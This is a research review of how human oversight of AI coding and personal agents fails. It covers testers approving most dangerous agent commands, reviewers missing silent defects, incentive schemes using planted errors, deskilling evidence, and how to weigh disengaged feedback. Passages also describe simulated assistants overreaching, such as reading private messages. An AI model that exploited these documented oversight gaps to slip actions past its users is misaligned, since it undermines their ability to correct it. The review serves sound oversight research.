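The decline over a session explains few of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 misses (4%). Most testers missed the command even when they were fresh, so fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation. They may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their normal work, or they may never have seen the prompts as something to review.

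The cause of the decline is also unclear. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts is more tired, has had more practice at approving, and has more reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who saw the command late.

The experiment does not show how the agent's reliability affects oversight, because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command. To measure that effect, researchers would have to show some people many dangerous commands and others few, in sessions of the same length.

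People did better in an experiment where errors were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions.

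The contrast with 13.6% fits the prevalence effect, but the two studies differ in many other ways. For example, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. A comparison within Yan's experiment supports the prevalence effect less. For a second group, a model automatically approved some of the harmless actions, so people answered only ten prompts, seven of which concerned overreach. If fewer prompts and more frequent errors made people more careful, this group should have done better, but it blocked 53.9%. Knowing that a model was also reviewing the actions may have made some people less careful.

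### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code and may reasonably have assumed that a dangerous command could do no real damage in a test environment. A developer who could lose a week's work has a better reason to read each prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic gives no false correction rate for the testers, so it is hard to tell whether they failed to recognise the danger or were reluctant to reject anything. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate, they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones poorly, with a d′ of about 0.8, compared with more than 3 for the people who supervised the Yale robots. But the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

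Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, it made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, and it says business customers who use the check produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The change gave Anthropic a reason to compare the check with typical users instead of careful reviewers. However, the difference is too large to dismiss for this reason. Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

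### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. These rates don't by themselves show how well people review the agent's work. A careful person would approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were harmless, and someone may reject a plan because they have thought of another requirement rather than because they found a flaw.

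Still, the difference shows that people do not approve everything an agent proposes. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A command may reveal much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command, while prompts about plans and file edits give more information. But poor information can't fully explain the testers' misses, because the commands they missed were clearly dangerous.

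People may also care more about whether the agent is doing the right task than about how it does the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

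Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, and the difference was not significant. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved.

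These are self-reports, but they suggest that someone can follow the direction of a task while paying little attention to the individual commands. A developer who judged an overseer's attention by how often the overseer rejected plans could therefore greatly overestimate how often the overseer would catch dangerous commands.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they let it take more actions without approval but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question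 or the user interrupts it.

These trends are compatible because automatic approval changes how a person can intervene. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting the next prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, while someone who has turned the prompts off can stop it only by interrupting. A developer who watches the agent's output and stops it when it starts to rewrite the wrong file may be overseeing it more actively than one who approves 40 prompts without reading them.

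But a higher interruption rate does not show that people catch more errors. Rejecting an approval prompt is also an intervention, so total interventions could have fallen while interruptions rose. Turns may also contain more actions when no approval prompts break them up. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns that contain five actions each, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns that contain 15 each. The experienced user then interrupts 0.6 times per 100 actions, compared with once for the new user.

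Many interruptions do not correct an error. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users were also unusually active, and may have worked differently from the typical newcomer from the start. The data covered accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

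The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people compensate for less careful approval with other safeguards. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review when the agent asked for permission. This association was significant in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type that the researchers tested. These developers were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and the survey did not measure how well they did this.

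Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A count of interventions can't show whether the employees began to miss more errors.

Agents sometimes ask for help themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As with the warnings given to drivers, these requests help only if the system detects that it has a problem.

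### Defects that pass the automatic checks

Overseers of coding agents also have to judge the finished code. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues compared defects that automatic checks caught with defects they missed. Each of the 36 participants did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment describing the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect and passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

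Participants readily noticed the visible defects and could not move on until the checks passed, but they resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

The agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so rare errors can't explain this low rate. As in Anthropic's experiment, people missed most of the errors even though they hadn't first seen a long run of good work. Part of the difficulty was knowing what to test. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would.

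Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the last three tasks, but they were more likely to recognise a defect. The improvement could come from the feedback, from practice, or from a suspicion that the study contained traps.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. When a task with a silent defect immediately followed one with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. This resembles the simulator study in which drivers' monitoring rose during a failure and fell afterwards.

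But the second figure comes from only six people, and the published counts are inconsistent. Elsewhere, Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants resolved 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of these 35, not 13. If the missing resolved defect belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18% and the difference is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.14 in a simple exact test). Participants also did about equally well overall whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

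### Feeling vigilant and finding the defect

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect.

| Silent defect | Share resolved | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merged classes that were back to back but did not overlap | 8% | 4.08 |
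| Dropped people who attended more than one class | 25% | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first status reading instead of its latest | 33% | 4.00 |
| Kept the first waiting-list request listed, not the earliest made | 45% | 4.27 |
| Treated the same tag as two if the capitals differed | 50% | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

The share of defects resolved varied about ninefold between tasks, but overseers' average confidence hardly changed. Seeing the results of the first three tasks did not make their confidence more accurate. A developer who asked overseers how sure they were would therefore learn little about which defects they had missed.

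Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were somewhat more informative. They averaged 4.14 when participants resolved a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But a participant who gave a higher rating than another had not necessarily checked more. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

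Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than checking more carefully. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, possibly reading or thinking, when they resolved a defect (62%, compared with 43%). Software that treated typing as a sign of engagement would have rated participants as less engaged on the tasks where they resolved a defect.

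Eye movements did not reliably indicate how closely people were checking. Across all participants, eyes paused less often when people resolved a defect than when they missed it (147 compared with 167 pauses per minute). But among the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed. The overall difference therefore probably reflected differences between people more than how closely they were checking.

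The physiological measures were even less useful. The pulse signal from participants' smart glasses was too noisy to analyse, and heart and breathing measures from a watch did not differ reliably between resolved and missed defects. Physical arousal gradually declined over the session while defect detection improved, so being calmer did not necessarily make participants worse overseers.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

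*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. Repeated requests for approval tire them. Over time, they lose the skill to judge the work they delegate, as Bainbridge warned. Developers may then train the next version on approvals from these tired and less skilled users, which rewards confident summaries that are easy to approve.

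The evidence partly supports the claim about fatigue. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, and many practitioners say they have become less careful. But the testers also had a low catch rate early on, which shows that people can oversee an agent badly before they get tired. Shorter sessions or breaks would therefore have prevented few of their misses.

The evidence on skill is weaker. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so a loss of programming skill would probably reduce the catch rate. If using agents had eroded participants' skills, those with more experience of agents might be expected to do worse, but they did no worse than the others. The study had only 36 participants, however, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Skilled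 programmers may also use agents most, which could hide a loss of skill.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers some evidence that people review agents' code differently as they gain experience. Reviewers approved more over time, while their comments fell by 28%. The paper considers habituation more likely than justified trust, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. This is not convincing, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the code should probably spend less time on it. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, even if they read every line.

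None of these studies tests whether poor approvals make the next version of an agent worse, but their results make the concern reasonable. For every dangerous command that Anthropic's testers blocked, they approved more than six. If people approve 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of harmless ones, an approval reduces the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11%. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

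*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Anthropic's usage data give the objection some support, since experienced users seem to replace routine approvals with interruptions. To learn whether this adaptation works, researchers would have to measure what share of errors already known to the researchers the same people catch after ten sessions and again after several hundred.

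## Planted errors, pay and practice for reviewers

People who approve a coding agent's commands often have little personal reason to read each one carefully. An employer could pay reviewers (overseers who check an AI's output before anyone uses it) for the accuracy of the final output, but this can become very expensive as the AI improves. Planting known errors and paying reviewers to find them may be much cheaper. Many airports already plant images of weapons in baggage scans. Both methods encourage effort, but neither helps much if reviewers have lost the skill to recognise an error.

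### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. In a simple model of it, the AI's output is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches a wrong output with probability *e*. Effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so each additional bit of effort costs more than the last. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays *R* for each output that is correct after review.

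The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *e*). The reviewer's expected gain per output is therefore

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *Rp* and raises the cost at the rate *e*. The reviewer does best where these rates are equal, so *e* = *Rp*.

If the employer wants reviewers to catch half of the errors (*e* = 0.5), *R* must be 5 when the AI's error rate is 10%, 50 when it is 1%, and 500 when it is 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per output in all three cases. The pay has to rise because nearly all of it is for outputs the AI got right by itself. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who reads nothing still earns 99.9% of the maximum.

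According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If all the errors fall in a known tenth of the tasks, the error rate there is ten times as high. By the formula, the reward per correct output can then be a tenth as large, and the employer has to pay it only on those tasks.

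The formula also assumes that reviewers know the error rate. If they think it is half its true value, they put in half the effort. Using a different model, Qi and Wang (2026) also find, in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, that people who overrate an AI can reduce their effort so much that a more capable AI makes the combined result worse.

### How general the problem is

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs and reviewers care only about their average pay, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort.

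Their second result covers any rule that pays more for more correct outputs and uses no other information about the work. It includes bonuses for passing a threshold and random spot checks. The expected payment must then be at least

μ⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*)),

where μ is the value the reviewer places on an amount of money and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, this minimum grows slowly. Each tenfold fall in the error rate adds a fixed amount to it, instead of multiplying it by ten. But it still has no upper limit.

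The theorem assumes that reviewers are rational and know both the error rate and the payment rule. It also assumes that each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional errors, and that full effort catches every error. It allows reviewers to dislike risk but not to seek it.

The theorem also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine reviewers 500 for each error they missed, they would choose *e* = 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1%, and the average fine would be only 0.25 per output. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error could cost them more than a thousand times what they earn per output.

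The proof's other condition is that one payment rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the rate can do better. In the simple model with an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of 824 for 1,000 correct outputs in a row also produces an effort of *e* = 0.5, and costs an average of only 0.50 per output. However, the employer has to check all 1,000 outputs and change the rule whenever the AI improves. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, the same bonus would produce an effort of only about 0.08.

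### A bonus for finding planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution. With probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's output with one it knows to be wrong, and pays the reviewer a bonus *b* for correcting it. The reviewer doesn't know which outputs contain a planted error. The expected gain per output is ρ*be* − *e*²/2, so the reviewer chooses

*e* = ρ*b*.

With planted errors, the reviewer's effort and expected bonus no longer depend on the AI's own error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays 10 for each one corrected, effort is again 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per output.

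Spot checks of ordinary outputs don't have this effect. Suppose the employer checks 5% of outputs and pays the reviewer 10 for each checked output that is correct. Effort is then 0.05 × 10 × *p*, where *p* is the error rate, or 0.0005 when *p* is 0.1%. At that rate, a reviewer who reads nothing passes 99.9% of these checks but misses every planted error.

The employer could also pay for each real error a reviewer corrects. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the payment depends on what the AI originally produced as well as on whether the final output is correct. The table compares four ways to get an effort of 0.5 from a reviewer at an error rate of 0.1%.

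| What the employer pays for | Payment | Average cost per output | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct output | 500 | About 500 | Mostly rewards the AI's work |
| 1,000 correct outputs in a row | 824 | 0.50 | The employer must check every output |
| Each real error corrected | 500 | 0.25 | A reviewer earns it about once in 2,000 outputs |
| Each planted error corrected | 10 | 0.25 | Reviewers may recognise planted errors |

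Planted errors keep the cost per output constant as real errors become rarer, so the cost per real error caught rises. At an effort of 0.5, the employer pays about 5 in bonuses for each real error caught when the error rate is 10%, 50 when it is 1%, and 500 when it is 0.1%. Planted errors can make reviewers work, but the work may not be worth paying for unless a missed error is very costly.

The model also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. This is unrealistic for approval prompts, where a reviewer who rejected every command would earn every bonus without reading anything. An employer would therefore also have to reward reviewers for approving commands known to be harmless.

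Yin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated reviewers who behave as the model predicts. In these simulations, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The savings partly follow from the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work with real people.

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) paid 180 people to classify distorted photographs with an AI's advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third group earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, but the flat bonus led people to solve images themselves for the extra money even when this made them less accurate. The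 researchers had chosen a third of the images because people did better than the AI on them, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to such bonuses when the AI is almost always right.

### Planted weapons in baggage scans

Airport security has much more practical experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the planted images are used to show screeners threats more often, give them regular feedback, and measure how many threats each screener finds. Under an EU regulation, screeners who find too few must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

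At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the planted threats. Earlier studies reported rates of about 80% and 90%. These are high rates for rare targets, but they don't show that planting threats improves the detection of real ones. To show that, researchers would have to compare how many real threats screeners find with and without planted images, and real threats are too rare to give a useful count. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the laboratory experiments on rare targets, where short periods of frequent targets with feedback raised detection but also false alarms.

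Scores for finding planted threats ignore false alarms, but they are more useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who find more planted threats also do better on a certification test.

### When reviewers recognise the test

Some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the threat sat at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no attacker would hide it. For example, one image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

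This doesn't mean that screeners recognise a third of planted threats at work, because the raters knew that every image contained one and could ask the software to outline it. Before they looked for specific flaws, they judged that only 14% of the images looked artificial overall. But people can respond to flaws they don't consciously notice.

When reviewers can recognise some planted errors, the measured catch rate can rise while real oversight gets worse. Suppose reviewers in the simple model recognise a third of the planted errors at a glance. When an output shows no sign of planting, they now think the chance of a planted error is about 3.4% instead of 5%, so their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.34. They catch all of the planted errors they recognise and 34% of the others. The measured catch rate rises from 50% to 56%, while the catch rate for real errors falls from 50% to 34%.

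If reviewers could tell which errors were planted, they would have no reason to check anything else. To make planted errors harder to recognise, Yin and colleagues suggest altering a correct output so that it resembles one of the AI's usual mistakes, or reusing real mistakes that reviewers corrected in the past. Reused mistakes look natural, but they include only errors that somebody noticed, so a reviewer who does well on them may still miss the kinds of error that no reviewer has caught.

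Planted errors also have to appear wherever real ones might. An airport could make its tests more realistic by planting threats only in bags, but screeners might then stop looking carefully at trays. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend planting more threats in bags while keeping some in trays. Similarly, if an employer planted errors only in a coding agent's deletion commands, reviewers could learn to check those and approve everything else.

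### Extra work and contaminated data

If an AI system makes errors in 0.1% of its outputs, a set of 1,000 outputs contains about one real error. Planting errors in 5% of the set adds 50 more. A reviewer who spends a minute on each output spends 50 minutes on the planted errors. Planting fewer saves time but makes each reviewer's measured catch rate less precise.

A planted error must also do no harm when the reviewer misses it. This is easy in baggage screening, because the weapon exists only in the image. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents used a dangerous command that could never run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting errors in agents' output more widely, because misses are direct evidence that a user's judgement has got worse. But if a doctor misses a wrong dose planted in a medical note, the software must remove it before anyone acts on the note. Some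 errors, such as a car swerving on a public road, are too dangerous to plant.

Planted errors can also distort training data. If reviewers catch half of all errors in the example of 1,000 outputs, they correct, on average, about 25 planted errors and 0.5 real ones. About 98% of these corrections would then fix mistakes that the AI hadn't made. If training treats uncorrected outputs as approved, the AI would also learn from the 25 planted errors that reviewers missed. Developers therefore need to label every planted error and leave it out of training, although they can still use the results to estimate how reliable a reviewer's other feedback is.

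Yin and colleagues do something similar when they use reviewed data to estimate an average. They discard the planted items and give the remaining ones slightly more weight. If 5% of the items are planted, the employer needs about 5% more reviewed items to get the same precision.

### Detection without AI after using it

Well-paid reviewers who try hard may still miss errors because they have lost skill. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

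Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

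The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences (odds ratio 0.69), but other things may have changed too. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The doctors may also have been much busier in the second period, which could explain the fall. The study covers 795 colonoscopies before the introduction of AI and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI.

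Other measures changed less clearly. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed about the same, although the doctors found too few for a precise comparison. Budzyń and two colleagues later described the study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions. Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that the published paper carries a correction.

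Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time to lose skills built over decades. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used such software. One expert quoted by Britain's Science Media Centre also said doctors might have been putting less effort into their own decisions.

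A larger follow-up in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
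|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. But the Norwegian study left out smaller polyps, which may account for much of the Polish decline. It also tested doctors after they had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The result for less experienced doctors is harder to interpret, because ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and some of them did few colonoscopies in the last period.

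Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although the doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. On current evidence, a temporary change in how doctors search seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill.

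### What practice could preserve

Bauer gives a formula for how much work people must do themselves to maintain their skill:

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ).

Here *h* is the share of cases that people work through instead of just approving, π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from a failure, and γ is how quickly their skill fades. The required share rises as failures become rarer. Bauer estimates it at 75% for software development, with a failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%.

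These figures depend on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. This seems too strong, because a radiologist who reads a scan alone and later sees the biopsy result can learn from it even if the AI was right. Under Bauer's assumption, planted errors would help a little if people learned as much from them as from real ones. Raising the share of wrong outputs in radiology from 10% to 15% would lower the required share of cases only from 92% to about 88%.

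Planted errors are probably best at preserving the skills they directly exercise. A reviewer who regularly finds planted errors in an AI's code, and learns afterwards which ones they missed, keeps the habit of checking and gets practice at recognising those kinds of defect. The reviewer doesn't get practice at designing a program from scratch, or at recognising errors of a kind nobody has thought to plant. Likewise, a pilot who finds false readings on a screen practises monitoring, but not the smooth control movements that Bainbridge expected to fade.

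The form of the planted error also matters. In colonoscopy, a false mark on healthy tissue would test whether a doctor can reject bad advice, but it would not exercise the unaided search that seemed to decline in Poland. To give doctors practice at that search, the software could occasionally hide its mark on a suspected polyp, wait to see whether the doctor finds the polyp, and reveal the mark before the camera moves on. This would work only for polyps the software had detected, so doctors would get no practice with the ones it tends to miss.

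Doctors can practise the whole task by working without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, in simulation or in routine work. They argue that it isn't harmful in itself for doctors to shift their attention to other parts of the job, provided they can still manage when the AI fails.

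But the Polish doctors already had a lot of unaided practice. After the AI arrived, they did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the study (47%) without it, and detection in those procedures still fell. If AI caused the fall, switching it off for almost half the procedures wasn't enough to prevent it. Feedback on what they had missed might have helped more than extra unaided practice. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, which would let them test this.

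## Whether a learner should discount feedback given under low engagement

Pay, planted errors and practice can make overseers more attentive, but some feedback will still come from people who are barely watching. A developer could discount this feedback by giving it less weight in training. This is usually right when the feedback is silence, since a distracted person is often silent about good and bad actions alike, but it can be a mistake with corrections, because someone who rarely checks may still be right when they intervene.

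### How much a correction or a silence reveals

By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that an action was wrong by a factor. The factor is the probability of seeing that evidence if the action was wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action was right. If *h* is the catch rate and *f* is the false correction rate, then:

- a correction multiplies the odds of an error by *h* / *f*
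- silence multiplies them by (1 − *h*) / (1 − *f*)

The table applies this to three made-up overseers.

| Overseer | *h* | *f* | Factor for a correction | Factor for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.105 |
| Passive | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.714 |
| Clicking at random | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Factors from independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add and are a natural measure of weight. By this measure, a correction from the passive overseer carries about 94% of the weight of one from the attentive overseer, while silence carries only about 15%. The passive overseer misses most errors but also seldom objects to a correct action, so a correction is still strong evidence of an error.

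If the system's error rate is 1%, a correction from the attentive overseer raises the probability of an error to 15%, and one from the passive overseer raises it to 13%. Silence from the attentive overseer lowers it to 0.1%, but silence from the passive one lowers it only to 0.7%.

The random clicker intervenes equally often whether the action is right or wrong, so neither its corrections nor its silence carries any information about the action. The kind of disengagement therefore matters more than the amount. Suppose an overseer is attentive a third of the time. If they do nothing the rest of the time, every correction comes from an attentive moment, so a correction is still 18 times as likely when the action is wrong as when it is right. If they instead reject 10% of actions at random while inattentive, that factor falls to 4.4. Silence is about equally weak evidence in both cases.

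The result for corrections also depends heavily on *f*. If the passive overseer wrongly corrected 5% of correct actions instead of 2%, the factor would fall from 15 to 6. Anthropic's testers may be closer to this less favourable case. If they rejected harmless commands as often as ordinary users do, a rejection would multiply the odds of danger by about 4.5.

These factors concern only whether something was wrong. A distracted driver's late swerve can be strong evidence of an error but a poor guide to when the error began or how to drive normally. A developer could therefore trust the swerve as a sign of an error, give it little weight as an example to copy, and treat a longer stretch of driving before it as doubtful. Delay ratings like those Zhu and colleagues collected could help set the length of that stretch.

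### Why a single discount can fail

In the earlier example, a delivery robot passes too close to a wall ten times and receives three corrections. Suppose the learner starts with even odds that the manoeuvre is wrong and treats the ten responses as independent.

| How the learner weighs the feedback | Conclusion about the manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| Assumes an attentive overseer | About 1,200 to 1 that it is fine |
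| Same, but gives all feedback 15% of its weight | About 3 to 1 that it is fine |
| Uses the passive overseer's two factors | About 320 to 1 that it is wrong |

Discounting all feedback equally makes the learner less confident but doesn't correct its wrong answer, because the seven silences still outweigh the three corrections. To reach the right answer, the learner must discount silence much more than corrections.

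The last figure probably implies too much certainty, because the responses may not be independent. If the overseer cannot recognise a certain kind of error, a hundred silences about it are hardly more informative than one. But a learner that applied the silence factor once for each silence would assign a probability close to 1 to the error being acceptable.

### Estimating each person's error rates

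To use these factors, a developer has to estimate *h* and *f* for real people. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Its example is compiling patient records. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's answer to each question, and uses it to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then uses these rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

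It is important to estimate each kind of mistake separately, because overall accuracy can be very misleading when errors are rare. When 1% of actions are errors, the attentive overseer in the first table responds correctly to 95% of actions and the passive one to 97%. Someone who never intervenes scores 99%, so a developer who weighted feedback by overall accuracy would give that person the most weight.

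The method also needs several people to judge the same cases, but a car usually has one driver and a coding agent one user. In its basic form, it assumes that observers make mistakes independently, so if most reviewers miss the same subtle defect, the few who notice it can look unreliable. It also estimates a single pair of rates for each person, although people can get much worse within a session, as Anthropic's testers did. A developer could estimate separate rates for different parts of a session, but this would take more data.

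### What people mean by silence

Even an attentive person's silence can have different meanings. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes two studies in which volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. They could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The paper sorts 227 training sessions by the situations in which the volunteer gave feedback more than half of the time.

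| Strategy | Right actions | Wrong actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually rewarded | Usually punished | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Usually rewarded | Usually silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually punished | 6 |
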